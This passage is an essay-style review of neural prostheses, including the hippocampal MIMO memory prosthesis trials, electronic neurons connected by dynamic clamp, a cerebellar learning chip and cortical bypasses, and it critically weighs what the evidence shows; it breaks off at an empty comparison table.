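Signals enter the hippocampus from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, pass through the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1, and leave through the subiculum. In *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*, Song, Harway and colleagues (2014) describe this path as turning short-term memories into a form suitable for long-term storage, but acknowledge that how it does so is still largely unclear.

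CA3 cells excite one another as well as CA1. According to *Advances in neuroprostheses*, these connections help CA3 link the parts of an experience and recover a whole pattern from a fragment, as when a few notes bring back a song. CA1 combines the signal from CA3 with a direct signal from the entorhinal cortex.

The group's slice experiments replaced CA3. In living animals and people, CA3 stays in the circuit and supplies the device's input, and the device sends pulses to CA1. The model therefore stands in for the steps between a CA3 spike and a CA1 spike, which are transmission across the synapses between the two regions and the summing of inputs in each CA1 cell.

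### How the model predicts spikes

The model is called multi-input, multi-output, or MIMO, because it takes spikes from many CA3 cells and predicts spikes in many CA1 cells. It works in steps of 2 milliseconds. At each step it calculates a total for each CA1 cell:

w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε(t)

The model predicts a spike if w(t) reaches a threshold θ. The term u is the effect of CA3 spikes over the past two seconds, and a is the effect of the CA1 cell's own recent spikes, which can make it less likely to fire again immediately. Random noise, ε, represents the natural variability of neurons.

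Most of the calculation is in u:

u(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(τ) + Σ k₂(τ₁, τ₂)

k₀ is a constant baseline. The first sum has one term for each recent CA3 spike, and k₁(τ) is the effect of a spike τ milliseconds ago. Each CA3 cell has its own curve k₁. The second sum has one term for each pair of spikes from the same CA3 cell, so two spikes together can have more or less effect than they would separately.

Suppose θ is 1 and k₀ is 0. CA3 cell A fired 10 and 30 milliseconds ago, and cell B fired 20 milliseconds ago. The curves give 0.4 and 0.2 for A's two spikes, 0.3 for B's spike, and an extra 0.25 for the pair from A. Then u is 1.15, which is above θ, so the CA1 cell should fire if the noise is negligible. If the CA1 cell itself fired 4 milliseconds ago and a is −0.5, the total is 0.65, which is below θ, so the cell should not fire.

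To find the curves, the researchers record CA3 and CA1 while an animal or person does a memory task. They then adjust the curves to make the recorded CA1 spikes as probable as possible. Dozens of CA3 cells need a lot of curves, and a session has only about 100 trials, so the fitting method sets a curve to zero unless it clearly improves the predictions. The resulting model relates CA3 spikes to CA1 spikes without describing the synapses between them. The philosopher Carl Craver has used this prosthesis to argue that a device can work without showing how the natural part works.

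### Whether the predicted spikes carry a memory

Song and colleagues tested the model on two rats doing a two-lever task. One lever appears, on the left or the right, and the rat presses it. The lever then disappears, and the rat has to poke its nose into a lit opening on the opposite wall until a delay ends. Both levers then appear, and the rat gets a reward for pressing the one it did not press before.

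The researchers trained a classifier to identify whether the lever was on the left or the right from the spikes around the first press. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

| Spikes given to the classifier | First rat | Second rat |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded in CA3 | 100% (26 cells) | 100% (43 cells) |
| Recorded in CA1 | 100% (19 cells) | 91.3% (17 cells) |
| Predicted for CA1 by the model | 91% | 87.5% |

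The classifier could read the predicted CA1 spikes in place of the recorded ones without adjustment. This was a much closer match than in the rats with cochlear implants, where a decoder trained on tones failed on the implant's signal. But the comparison unfairly favors the memory prosthesis, because its predicted spikes existed only in a computer, and electrical pulses still had to produce them in living cells.

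Song and colleagues conclude that the model "re-encoded the memory representations", but the evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. The spikes came from the two seconds before and after the press, while the rat was at or near the lever, so the classifier may have detected the rat's position rather than what it would remember. Left or right is also only a single bit of information. The model does transmit that bit without being given a label for the lever the rat had pressed.

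### Slices and drugged rats

In 2006 the group described an early version of the device, in which a chip replaced CA3 in a slice of rat hippocampus. The researchers cut the fibres from the dentate gyrus to CA3, so CA3 was out of the circuit and signals could not reach CA1 by the natural route. The chip then received input from the dentate gyrus and stimulated CA1, whose responses resembled those in an uncut slice. Like the later slice work by Hsiao and colleagues, this result is evidence only about the signal.

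*A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (Berger, Hampson and colleagues, 2011) reports a rat experiment that also measured behaviour. Rats did the lever task while the model ran in real time, and electrodes in CA1 delivered the model's patterns as pulses around the first press. The pulses improved performance in normal rats. When the researchers then infused the hippocampus with a drug that interferes with signalling at its synapses, performance dropped, and the patterned pulses restored it.

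This is the closest anyone has come to stage replacement in a behaving animal with this device, and it is evidence that patterned pulses can make up for some of what the drug took away. It is still far from an artificial CA1, because the cells that received the pulses were alive, and the rat's own brain had to hold the information through the delay and act on it. The rat also needed to remember only one bit. It might learn that one pattern of pulses meant "left" and another meant "right", much as the gerbils in the infrared laser experiment learned that a flash meant water. It would then have an extra cue to remember, whether or not the pattern resembled its normal memory of the lever.

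The group's later rat experiments give some support to explanations of this kind. After many sessions of stimulation, rats gradually improved even on trials without pulses. Something in their brains must have changed, because the device's calculations during a trial can't explain gains on trials when it didn't stimulate.

In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013) sent patterns of hippocampal activity from one rat to another. The donors were well trained on a memory task with delays of up to 30 seconds, in which accuracy falls steadily as the delay gets longer. The recipients knew the task but had never done it with a delay. They did better on the delays when they received electrical pulses based on the donors' activity.

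The researchers took this as a transfer of information between brains. But no two rats have matching neurons, so an electrode in the recipient can't have been next to the same cells as its counterpart in the donor. If the pattern still worked, then either different rats' brains represent left and right in a similar coarse layout, or the pulses helped in a less specific way. Either way, the benefit did not depend on reproducing each cell's own spikes.

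### Monkeys

The monkeys did a harder task: they saw a picture, waited, and then picked it out from several others. Hampson and colleagues reported in 2013 that MIMO stimulation while the animals viewed the first picture improved their later choices on difficult trials. *Distributed encoding of spatial and object categories in primate hippocampal microcircuits* describes pulses of 20 microamps, each lasting a thousandth of a second, delivered at the CA1 sites where the researchers had recorded. It also describes a case in which stimulation made performance favour targets at one position on the screen. This suggests the pulses can influence what an animal encodes, rather than just making it more alert. However, these monkeys had working hippocampi, so the pulses were added to CA1's normal activity.

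### The first human trial

The human participants were patients with severe epilepsy whose doctors had already placed electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began. The electrodes gave the researchers access to single neurons in the hippocampus, but usually for only a few days. The researchers recorded from CA3 and CA1 in one session, fitted the model, and stimulated in a later session.

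Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested eight people. Seven did a picture-matching task like the monkeys', and six, including five of those seven, later had to recognise the pictures. Trials with the model's pulses alternated with trials with random pulses and trials with none. With the model's pulses, scores were 37% higher on the matching task and about 35% higher on the recognition test. These increases are relative, so a rise from 50% to 68.5% correct would count as 37%.

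Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reported that the researchers identified a patient's own code for memory and used it to "write in" that code. This description is easy to misread. The MIMO model predicted CA1 activity from the patient's own CA3 activity. It had no information about which picture was on the screen, so any information about the picture came from the patient's brain.

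The random pulses, an important control, left scores unchanged or made them worse, so the improvement wasn't just an effect of putting current into the hippocampus. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists earlier experiments by Fernández, Coleshill, Lacruz and their colleagues in which direct stimulation of the human hippocampus impaired memory for words, objects or faces. Improving memory by stimulating the same structure is therefore unusual, even in a study of eight people.

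### Larger trials and weaker results

The group then tried a simpler approach, using fixed patterns instead of predicting spikes live. A "memory decoding model" produces a four-second pattern for each patient and each of five kinds of picture: animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. The patterns are based on spikes that distinguish one category from the others in that patient's recordings. If the patient is about to memorise a picture of a dog, the device delivers the animal pattern.

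A fixed pattern of this kind has no live input from CA3, so it doesn't replace a stage of processing. It is closer to a test of whether researchers know enough of the neural code to write a memory themselves.

In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022) combined results from 24 people tested with one or both models. They measured memory as the percentage of trials in which a patient later recognised the picture. They compared the MIMO model's stimulation with random pulses, and the fixed patterns usually with the pattern for the wrong category.

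| Model and patients | No pulses | Model's pulses | Control pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMO, impaired memory (5) | 54.9% | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| MIMO, normal memory (6) | 77.1% | 88.2% | 73.3% |
| Fixed patterns, impaired memory (9) | 65.2% | 77.8% | 63.7% |
| Fixed patterns, normal memory (10) | 71.4% | 80.9% | 73.9% |

Every group did better with the model's pulses. The researchers emphasise that people with impaired memory gained more, especially those who had had a serious head injury. The pulses may supply something a damaged hippocampus lacks, but people who start at 55% also have more room to improve than people who start at 77%. Four patients with a serious head injury and normal memory started at 84.9% and scored 84.6% with the pulses.

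There are good reasons to be cautious about the figures in the table. The researchers grouped patients by injury and memory only after the experiment, which left some groups with only one or two people. Some of their statistical tests seem to treat several scores from the same patient as independent, which makes chance differences more likely to look significant. Most seriously, they excluded the trials with pictures of buildings because stimulation with the fixed patterns had always lowered scores on them. They argued that the category was badly designed because it mixed houses with bridges and arenas. That may be true, but removing the category with the worst results makes the method look better than it should.

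*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) included the buildings category and reported results separately for each patient and category. Twelve of its 14 patients were also in the 2022 study, so it is mostly a closer look at the same people, not an independent replication.

The patients memorised pictures while up to 16 electrode channels delivered pulses of 150 microamps. Some trials used the pattern for the right category, some used a pattern for a wrong one, and some had no pulses. Between 15 and 75 minutes later, the patients rated how familiar each picture looked. The researchers had enough trials to compare scores with and without pulses for 67 combinations of patient and category.

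| Pattern used | Significant increase | Significant decrease | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right category | 9 | 5 | 53 |
| Wrong category | 7 | 9 | 51 |

When each patient's categories were combined, three patients improved with the right patterns and four got worse. Random pulses lowered scores in all five patients who received them.

The pulses probably did affect memory. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce three or four significant results in 67, but there were 14. The data don't establish that the right pattern helped. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would occur about 42% of the time. Patterns for the wrong category changed scores just as often as patterns for the right one, so there is little sign that the patterns carried the intended content. The researchers say the patterns were less specific than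 they had intended.

All nine increases came from the six patients who had impaired memory and received pulses on both sides of the brain. Five of these six improved in at least one category. This might indicate whom the device could help, but it again comes from a subgroup in a small trial. Each patient had only six or seven trials with the right pattern for each category, so the study had about a 10% chance of detecting a true effect for any one combination of patient and category. With so little power, significant results tend to exaggerate the size of the effect.

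These results weaken the case for writing in memories more than the case for the MIMO model, which uses the patient's live CA3 activity. But the MIMO evidence in people comes from a few patients tested by one group. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a review published in August 2026, still cites the trial of eight patients as its proof of concept and notes that nobody has established whether the effect holds in larger groups or other tasks.

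### Helping the hippocampus or replacing it

To tell replacement from assistance, an experimenter has to vary both whether the natural stage works and whether the device is on. If performance falls when the stage stops working and recovers when the device is turned on, the device has made up for at least some of what the stage did. The experiments on drugged rats made both changes. The human trials compared the hippocampus with and without stimulation, but the natural stage kept working throughout, and CA1 fired in response to its usual inputs while the electrodes stimulated it.

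Extra pulses could improve memory without taking over any of the calculation, perhaps by strengthening a pattern that CA1 was already producing. They might also encourage the slow rhythms that accompany successful learning. Roeder and colleagues suggested this in 2022, noting that their device never delivers more than 20 pulses a second on a channel. The random pulses count against a purely rhythmic explanation for the MIMO results, but not against the idea that the model's pulses reinforce existing activity.

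Stimulation can improve memory without replicating neural signals. *Biomarker-Guided Brain Stimulation for Memory Loss* reports on 47 patients whose brain activity a classifier monitored for signs that memory was about to lapse. When it detected one, electrodes stimulated near fibre tracts in the side of the temporal lobe. Memory improved in a double-blind comparison with sham stimulation. The device chose when to stimulate but did not predict what CA1 or any other stage would have sent.

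Improved recall in a person, however large, can't show that a device has taken over the work of the hippocampus. A convincing test would silence the path from CA3 to CA1 in an animal, run the model on live CA3 spikes, and use new material that wasn't used to fit the model. It would also compare the model's pulses with equally strong pulses in the wrong order. The rat experiment has some of these features, but choosing between two familiar levers is too easy to show whether the model can handle anything new.

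### What the model leaves out

Song and colleagues recorded at most 43 CA3 cells and 19 CA1 cells in their rats, while a rat has hundreds of thousands of neurons in each region. The classifier's success shows a small sample can be enough to tell left from right, because many cells carry the same information. A memory of a particular afternoon presumably depends on finer differences, and no experiment has tested whether a few dozen cells are enough to capture them.

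Stimulation loses more detail because the MIMO model predicts spikes for individual neurons, but current spreads and each pulse excites neighbouring cells too. In the 2024 trial, Roeder and colleagues calculated the stimulation patterns for each channel instead of each neuron, since one channel could pick up several cells. The device therefore records in finer detail than it stimulates, and matching the predicted spikes in software doesn't guarantee that the tissue will produce them.

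The calculation is also simpler than the natural one. In the earlier example, cell A's two spikes had an extra effect of 0.25 because they came from the same cell. If they had come from two different cells with the same curves, u would have been 0.9 without the extra effect, and the model would have predicted no spike. Real CA1 cells may well respond differently to particular combinations of CA3 cells, and this version of the model can represent that only through the threshold. The model also has no separate term for direct input from the entorhinal cortex, and it ignores anything that happened more than two seconds earlier.

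Researchers also need recordings from a working CA3 and CA1 to fit the curves, but the people who most need a replacement lack these working regions. Designers of retinal implants face the same difficulty with eyes that are already blind. Roeder and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2022, and it is one reason they are interested in fixed patterns and in transferring patterns from one brain to another. Stimulating CA1 also requires surviving CA1 cells. If disease had destroyed them, the device would have to drive the subiculum instead, which none of these experiments tried.

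The model's most important omission is learning. Synapses between CA3 and CA1 change with experience, and neuroscientists have studied these changes for decades as a likely basis of memory. The model's curves stay fixed after fitting. This hardly matters in a trial that lasts a few days, because the living hippocampus can still learn. Over months or years, a natural stage would respond differently to the same CA3 spikes as the animal learned, while the model would keep making the same predictions.

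## Electronic parts inside living neural circuits

The hippocampal prosthesis predicts the spikes of many CA1 cells at once, but nobody has used it to replace a particular neuron. Other researchers have replaced single neurons with electronics, mostly in small circuits from lobsters and crabs, where they can identify every cell. When a team in San Diego disabled one neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit, the circuit lost its rhythm. The rhythm returned when they connected a few dollars' worth of electronics in the neuron's place.

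These experiments are the closest anyone has come to replacing a nervous system neuron by neuron. Most tested only a neuron's electrical functions, and only briefly.

### How dynamic clamp connects living and artificial neurons

An electronic neuron can't release a chemical messenger, so it can't form an ordinary synapse with a living cell. A technique called dynamic clamp gets around this by injecting the current that a synapse would have produced:

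1. An electrode inside the living neuron reads the voltage across its membrane.
2. A computer or circuit calculates how much current an artificial partner would send into the cell at that voltage.
3. An electrode injects the current, which changes the voltage, and the loop starts again.

*Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons* (Renaud-Le Masson et al., 1992) used such a loop to connect model neurons to a living network. In *Response of gonadotropin‐releasing hormone neurons from female mice to dynamic‐clamp‐simulated GABAergic conductances* (2026), each loop took about 21 microseconds, so the current could change 47 times during a single spike. *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs* (2026) used 40,000 updates a second to imitate the signals that retinal ganglion cells receive from the rest of the retina.

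A common equation for the current is:

I = g × S × (E − V)

V is the living neuron's voltage, E is the voltage towards which the synapse pushes it, and g is the synapse's maximum strength. S runs from 0 to 1 and describes how far the synapse is switched on. In the lobster's stomach circuit, it depends on the voltage of the sending neuron, Vₛ, and settles within about 10 milliseconds at:

S = tanh((Vₛ − θ) / k), or 0 if Vₛ is below θ

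Here θ is the voltage at which the sending neuron starts to release its messenger, and k determines how steeply the release rises after that. For an inhibitory synapse, Pinto, Varona and colleagues set E at −80 millivolts, θ at −50 and k at 10 in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*.

Suppose g is 100 nanosiemens and the sending neuron is at −45 millivolts, so S is 0.46. If the living neuron is at −50 millivolts, it receives −1.4 nanoamps, which makes it less likely to fire. At −70 millivolts, it receives only −0.5 nanoamps. The current through a natural synapse also depends on the receiving neuron's voltage, so the system has to keep measuring that voltage instead of playing back a fixed current.

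Dynamic clamp can also change a connection between two living cells. *Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network*, published in 2025, analysed recordings from 11 lobsters in which a dynamic-clamp current altered one natural synapse. With the right settings, the current could cancel or even reverse the synapse's effect. The main practical limit is the number of cells. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* explains that the method depends on electrodes inside the neurons, so researchers can connect only one or a few living cells at a time.

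### A missing neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit

The San Diego experiment used the pyloric circuit, a group of 14 neurons in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion. These neurons fire in repeating bursts that make muscles squeeze and relax, moving shredded food out of the stomach.

The team first studied the cells in isolation. According to the university's announcement, UCSD (1999), a neuron's detailed biology involves hundreds of variables, but three were enough to capture how it fired. The researchers then built a circuit from $7.50 worth of parts that solves three equations. With the constants that Pinto and colleagues give for a later version, whose fourth variable can be disconnected, the equations are:

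dx/dt = y + 3x² − x³ − 0.99z + 3.024

dy/dt = 1.01 − 5.0128x² − y

dz/dt = 0.00215 × (3.966(x + 1.605) − z)

x stands for the membrane voltage, y for a fast current and z for a slow one. Together, x and y produce spikes. While the neuron is firing, z builds up and pulls the voltage down, until the firing stops. Then z falls again and the next burst begins. The small number 0.00215 makes z change slowly, so each burst contains several spikes.

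*Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (Szucs, Varona and colleagues, 2000) describes connecting this electronic neuron to living cells that were missing the anterior burster, the neuron that normally sets the pace. Without it, the remaining cells fired irregularly. Regular bursts returned when the electronic neuron exchanged current with them in proportion to the difference in voltage, as cells joined by a direct electrical connection do. This happened whether the electronic neuron fired regularly or irregularly on its own.

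The researchers judged success by the pattern of bursts in voltage recordings, not by whether food moved through a stomach. Two of them, Abarbanel and Selverston (2000), write in *Physics and Medicine* that the electronic neuron restored the circuit's natural activity, and that muscles could not have interpreted the irregular signals. But their account gives no figures for how closely the restored rhythm matched an intact one.

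Pinto and colleagues used a more exact measure for pairs of neurons. They filtered out the spikes, subtracted one cell's slow voltage from the other's, and divided the standard deviation of the difference by that of one cell's voltage. A result of 0 means the two cells' slow voltages rise and fall together. When they reversed the sign of the electrical connection, both living and electronic pairs switched abruptly from bursting together to bursting in turn. They call the agreement excellent but only qualitative, because they recorded living pairs at far fewer connection strengths than electronic pairs.

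An electronic circuit can match the rhythm of a living one and still differ from it within each burst. *Real-time biomimetic Central Pattern Generators in an FPGA for hybrid experiments* compares a digital version of the circuit that paces a leech's heartbeat with recordings from living leeches.

| | Living circuit | Digital circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one cycle | 10 to 12 s | 11.2 s |
| Share of the cycle spent firing | 57% | 46% |
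| Average spikes per second in a burst | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Spikes per second at the start | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Spikes per second at the peak | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Spikes per second at the end | 5.8 | 9.3 |

The two circuits have nearly the same cycle length and average firing rate. But the living neurons start slowly, speed up and slow down again, whereas the digital ones fire at a much steadier rate.

The lobster experiment also left out most of a neuron's chemistry. Living cells in this ganglion change their firing in response to dopamine, serotonin and many other substances that arrive through nerves and blood. The electronic neuron had no receptors for these substances, so an experimenter would have to adjust its settings by hand to imitate their effects. Neurons also affect their neighbours weakly through the electric fields around them. *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* suggests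 that analog hardware could imitate this, but the San Diego circuit had no part designed for it.

The electronic neuron also didn't adapt. Prinz and Marder, in *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, added a model neuron to the same kind of lobster circuit. This slowed the rhythm, but over the next few hours the living part of the circuit sped up. An electronic neuron with fixed settings can't take part in adjustments like this, though a healthy neuron presumably would, and a short test wouldn't reveal the difference.

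UCSD announced that the next step was to replace the other neurons one at a time. That would have been a small-scale version of the swap in the gradual replacement argument, but nobody seems to have reported completing it.

### Whether the type of neuron matters

The San Diego team adjusted their circuit's output to suit the particular cells it was joining. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had given a reason for such matching in the late 1980s, when he argued that different types of neuron are not interchangeable, even if they have the same connections and release the same chemical messenger. For example, a neuron from the thalamus couldn't replace one from the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, because its ion channels would make it respond differently to the same input.

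Llinás's claim gives reason to think that an electronic part replacing a neuron has to copy the neuron's own electrical behaviour as well as its wiring. The claim is sometimes misread as saying nearly the opposite, that connections alone determine what a neuron does. It isn't about materials, so it gives no reason to think that an electronic part can't replace a neuron.

*Blue plaque review series* describes an experiment that fits this view. Sharp and colleagues used dynamic clamp to make two motor neurons from a crab's stomach circuit inhibit each other. They also gave each cell an artificial version of a current that switches on when a neuron is inhibited and pushes its voltage back up. The pair then worked as an oscillator, firing in turn. The researchers gave the cells this new function partly by changing how each one responded to inhibition.

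However, a rhythm is fairly easy to restore, because many different components can sustain one. *Rhythmogenesis in a hybrid system* linked a living neuron from the inferior olive to four simple electronic oscillators. Each oscillator on its own produced only a wave that died away, but a single pulse could set the hybrid oscillating continuously. Jung, Brauer and Abbas, in *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, connected a lamprey's spinal cord to an electronic version of its movement circuit and also got stable oscillations. The electronic neuron in the lobster restored the rhythm even when its own firing was irregular, so the rhythm was evidently not very sensitive to the regularity of that firing. The restored rhythm is good evidence that the electronic neuron did what the circuit needed, but weaker evidence that it closely resembled the neuron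 it replaced.

### Passing signals through a hybrid thalamus

A circuit that passes on information is a harder test, because a regular output isn't enough. Visual signals travel from the eye to the cortex through relay neurons in the thalamus. The relay neurons also excite inhibitory neurons, which inhibit them in return.

In *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits* (2002), Le Masson and colleagues rebuilt this loop from living and artificial parts and fed it simulated retinal signals. When they raised the inhibitory feedback above a critical strength, the loop began to oscillate and the relay neuron's spikes no longer followed the retinal input. They compare this to sleep, when the cortex is largely cut off from the senses. More of the output spikes coincided with input spikes when they weakened the feedback or applied noradrenaline, a chemical messenger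 linked to alertness.

The hybrid loop therefore reproduced the control of how much sensory information gets through, a function that matters to the rest of the brain. But the circuit was in a dish, with no eye sending it signals and no cortex receiving its output. The experiment also tested only how the feedback controls transmission at a given moment, not how the loop might change over weeks of use.

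An electronic part that matched a thalamic neuron only in a quiet dish could behave differently from it in a working brain. Thalamic neurons are usually thought to have two modes, relaying signals faithfully with single spikes when their voltage is relatively high and less accurately with bursts when it is low. *Synaptic background activity controls spike transfer from thalamus to cortex* (2005) reports that this division no longer holds when dynamic clamp adds random input like that from other active neurons.

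### Solid-state neurons fitted to recorded cells

The electronic neuron in the lobster circuit copied a firing pattern but not the ion channels that produce it. *Optimal solid state neurons* (Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) describes a silicon circuit that imitates individual types of channel, including the sodium channels that start a spike and the potassium channels that end it.

To fit the design to a living cell, the researchers injected a complicated current into a neuron in a slice of rat brain for ten seconds and recorded the voltage. A computer then searched for the settings that made the circuit's equations best reproduce about one second of the recording. They did this for a neuron from CA1 and one from a brainstem region that controls breathing, then tested the fitted equations on later parts of the recording and on other currents.

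They report that the predicted voltage agreed with the real one by 94 to 97%. That sounds almost perfect, but the measure is generous:

agreement = 1 − (root-mean-square error / full voltage range)

Suppose a neuron fires five times a second, and each spike is 100 millivolts high and lasts a millisecond. A model that matched the voltage between spikes exactly but never fired would have a root-mean-square error of about 7 millivolts. That is about 5% of the full range of 145 millivolts, so the model would score 95%.

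Spike timing is a better test, because spikes are what other neurons receive. The researchers also calculated a coincidence score, where 0 is the result expected by chance and 100% means every spike matches. In the examples they give, the CA1 neuron scored 29% and 43%, and the breathing neuron scored 56% and 71%.

Some of this shortfall probably comes from noise in living neurons, which would keep even a perfect copy from scoring 100%. When Abu-Hassan and colleagues fitted a simpler version of their circuit to a mathematical neuron with no noise, the circuit scored 91% and 97%. The obvious benchmark is how well a living neuron's spikes coincide across repeated trials with the same current. Without that figure, it's hard to tell how much of the mismatch is noise and how much is error in the design.

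Abu-Hassan and colleagues matched a neuron's response to current injected at its cell body while drugs blocked signals from other cells. Their design left out the active behaviour of the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its synapses, though they say a second section of circuitry could represent them. They compared the design with living cells by solving the circuit's equations on a computer, having separately checked that a simpler chip closely followed its own equations. The paper reports no test in which the device took a neuron's place in a living circuit, so it is stronger evidence about how to build a replacement than about whether one would work. Power shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since the circuit for the breathing neuron used 139 billionths of a watt while firing 240 times a second.

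### A chip that learned when to blink

Neither these artificial neurons nor the hippocampal model can learn. Hogri, Bamford and colleagues built a chip that can, which they describe in *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis* (2015). The chip imitates a circuit in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control the timing of movements.

If a puff of air repeatedly hits an animal's eye shortly after a sound, the animal learns to blink at the sound. Damage to the relevant part of the cerebellum permanently prevents this learning. In a healthy animal, Purkinje cells hold back the blink. When signals for the sound and the puff reach these cells together, the synapse that carries the sound signal weakens. The cells then pause firing earlier after each sound, which allows the blink.

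The chip had one artificial synapse, with a strength w, and worked as follows:

1. Electrodes in two structures that normally send signals to the cerebellum told the chip when the sound and the puff occurred. (In one rat, the puff signal came from a different site, where it was easier to detect.)
2. Each sound started a falling signal in the chip, which stood for the activity of a Purkinje cell. Its starting height depended on w.
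3. If the signal fell below a threshold during the sound, the chip stimulated the nucleus that controls the facial muscles, and the rat blinked.
4. If the puff arrived during the sound, the chip lowered w. If the sound came alone, it raised w.

Suppose, for example, that the signal starts at w and falls by one unit per millisecond, and that the threshold is 100. The sound lasts 400 milliseconds, and the puff comes 300 milliseconds after the sound starts. At first w is 520, so the signal would take 420 milliseconds to reach the threshold. The sound ends before then, so there is no blink. After enough pairings w falls to 400, and the blink comes at 300 milliseconds, at the same time as the puff.

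Electrical interference from the chip's own pulses also kept the blinks from coming earlier and earlier. The interference hid the puff for 150 milliseconds, so after a well-timed blink the chip detected a sound without a puff and raised w slightly. In a healthy brain, the cerebellum's output has much the same effect by blocking the puff signal.

The experiment used three deeply anaesthetised rats. The researchers first paired the sound with the puff and later played the sound alone, which should make a learned blink disappear.

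| | Rat 15 | Rat 20 | Rat 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds the chip detected | 71% | 40% | 55% |
| Puffs the chip detected | 93% | 29% | 43% |
| First blink | trial 53 | trial 56 | trial 17 |
| Trials with a blink, last third of pairings | 45% | 23% | 50% |
| Average time from sound to blink, last third of pairings | 313 ms | 342 ms | 169 ms |
| Trials with a blink, last third of sound-only trials | 0% | 0% | 10% |

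The results depended heavily on how well the chip could detect the brain's signals. Rat 20 learned worst and had the lowest detection rates. In rat 21, the chip often detected puffs that hadn't happened, which probably explains why the rat's blinks came early and never fully disappeared.

The chip learned that the puff followed the sound, and roughly when. But in rats 15 and 20, the average blink began just after the puff started, too late to protect the eye at first, whereas a healthy rat starts to blink 100 to 200 milliseconds before the puff. The chip's learning speed is weak evidence about the design, because the researchers had set the chip to learn within about 60 trials, while a rat usually needs 300 to 500.

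The rats' cerebellums were undamaged, but the anaesthetic prevented the rats from blinking by themselves. Every blink therefore came from the chip's electrodes, and spared tissue can't explain the result. Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues, who tested a related device in *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System* (2014), describe such anaesthesia as chemically inactivating the circuit. But anaesthetics affect the whole brain, so these experiments don't show that a chip could cope with the busier signals of an awake animal with a damaged cerebellum. Hogri and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests in awake animals.

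The single synapse replaced hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, in the cerebellum. It controlled whether and when the eye closed, but not how strongly or for how long. Nobody tested whether the chip could contribute to the cerebellum's other functions, such as coordinating a whole movement, or whether it could keep learning over months.

Hogri and colleagues compare the two kinds of memory device to two kinds of amnesia. A device like the hippocampal prosthesis can reproduce responses the brain had already learned, but can't learn new ones. Their chip can learn, but starts with none of the animal's earlier memories. A person who lost part of the brain would want a replacement that preserved what they had learned and could also learn new things.

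### Bypasses between areas that still work

The cerebellar chip determines when a response occurs, whereas a bypass leaves that timing to living tissue. Guggenmos and colleagues (2013) tested a very simple bypass in rats with an injury to the motor cortex. The injury had disrupted communication between two other areas, one that helps plan movement and one that processes touch, and left the rats bad at reaching for and grasping food. Whenever the device detected a spike in the planning area, it delivered a pulse to the touch area, and it ran continuously for weeks. Within two weeks, the rats' reaching was indistinguishable from before the injury.

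The ability to do the task therefore returned, but the device may not have replaced everything the lost connection did, because it passed on little more than when a neuron had fired. Besides relaying this signal, its pulses may have sped up a natural recovery by helping the brain rebuild its own connections. *Post-Ischemic Reorganization of Sensory Responses in Cerebral Cortex* found that four weeks after an injury of this kind, a touch on the forepaw produced activity in both areas, with a shared peak 50 milliseconds later, which suggests that new routes between them can form naturally. In *The impact of closed-loop intracortical stimulation on neural activity*, spike-triggered pulses raised firing rates and made firing more bursty within a single session.

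A monkey experiment suggests that an electronic bypass can strengthen a natural neural connection, and that the change can outlast the bypass. *Miniaturized Technologies for Enhancement of Motor Plasticity* describes how Jackson and colleagues recorded a neuron at one site in the motor cortex and stimulated a second site every time the neuron fired. After two days, they turned the bypass off and stimulated the first site. The wrist now moved more in the direction that the second site had controlled, while the output of a third site hadn't changed.

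The brain can also adapt quickly to a bypass. *Bypassing stroke-damaged neural pathways via a neural interface induces targeted cortical adaptation* describes an interface that used cortical activity to control the stimulation of a muscle after a stroke had cut the natural route. Activity first increased over a broad area, then concentrated at the site that controlled the device. When the researchers connected the device to a different site, the adaptation appeared to start again.

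Brain–spine interfaces provide the clearest evidence that a bypass can restore movement before much regrowth could occur. *Neurorestorative interventions involving bioelectronic implants after spinal cord injury* reports that monkeys with a partial spinal cord injury could support their weight and walk with such an interface within a week, without training. The device used cortical activity to detect when the leg should swing forward or bear weight, then stimulated the spinal cord accordingly.

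The man with the brain–spine interface used a device of the same general kind. It matched the timing and approximate strength of the movements he intended, but its electrical pulses to the sensory roots didn't replace the chemistry of the lost connections. Fibres from the brainstem normally release serotonin and noradrenaline in the spinal cord, which change how readily its neurons respond. His nervous system also changed during training, since he could later walk with the device off. Researchers don't know whether nerve fibres grew new branches or existing synapses became stronger, because they can't examine his spinal cord under a microscope as they could an animal's.

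## What a working prosthesis shows about the part it replaces

Even when a prosthesis restores a capacity, we often can't conclude that it does what the lost part did. A brain can learn to use a signal quite unlike the one it lost, and many tasks need only a little of what the lost part supplied. The table compares ten devices by task, performance, signal, experience and how much the nervous system adapted.

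| Device | What it replaces | Does the task return? | How close to normal? | Natural signal? | Natural experience? | Adaptation by the nervous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
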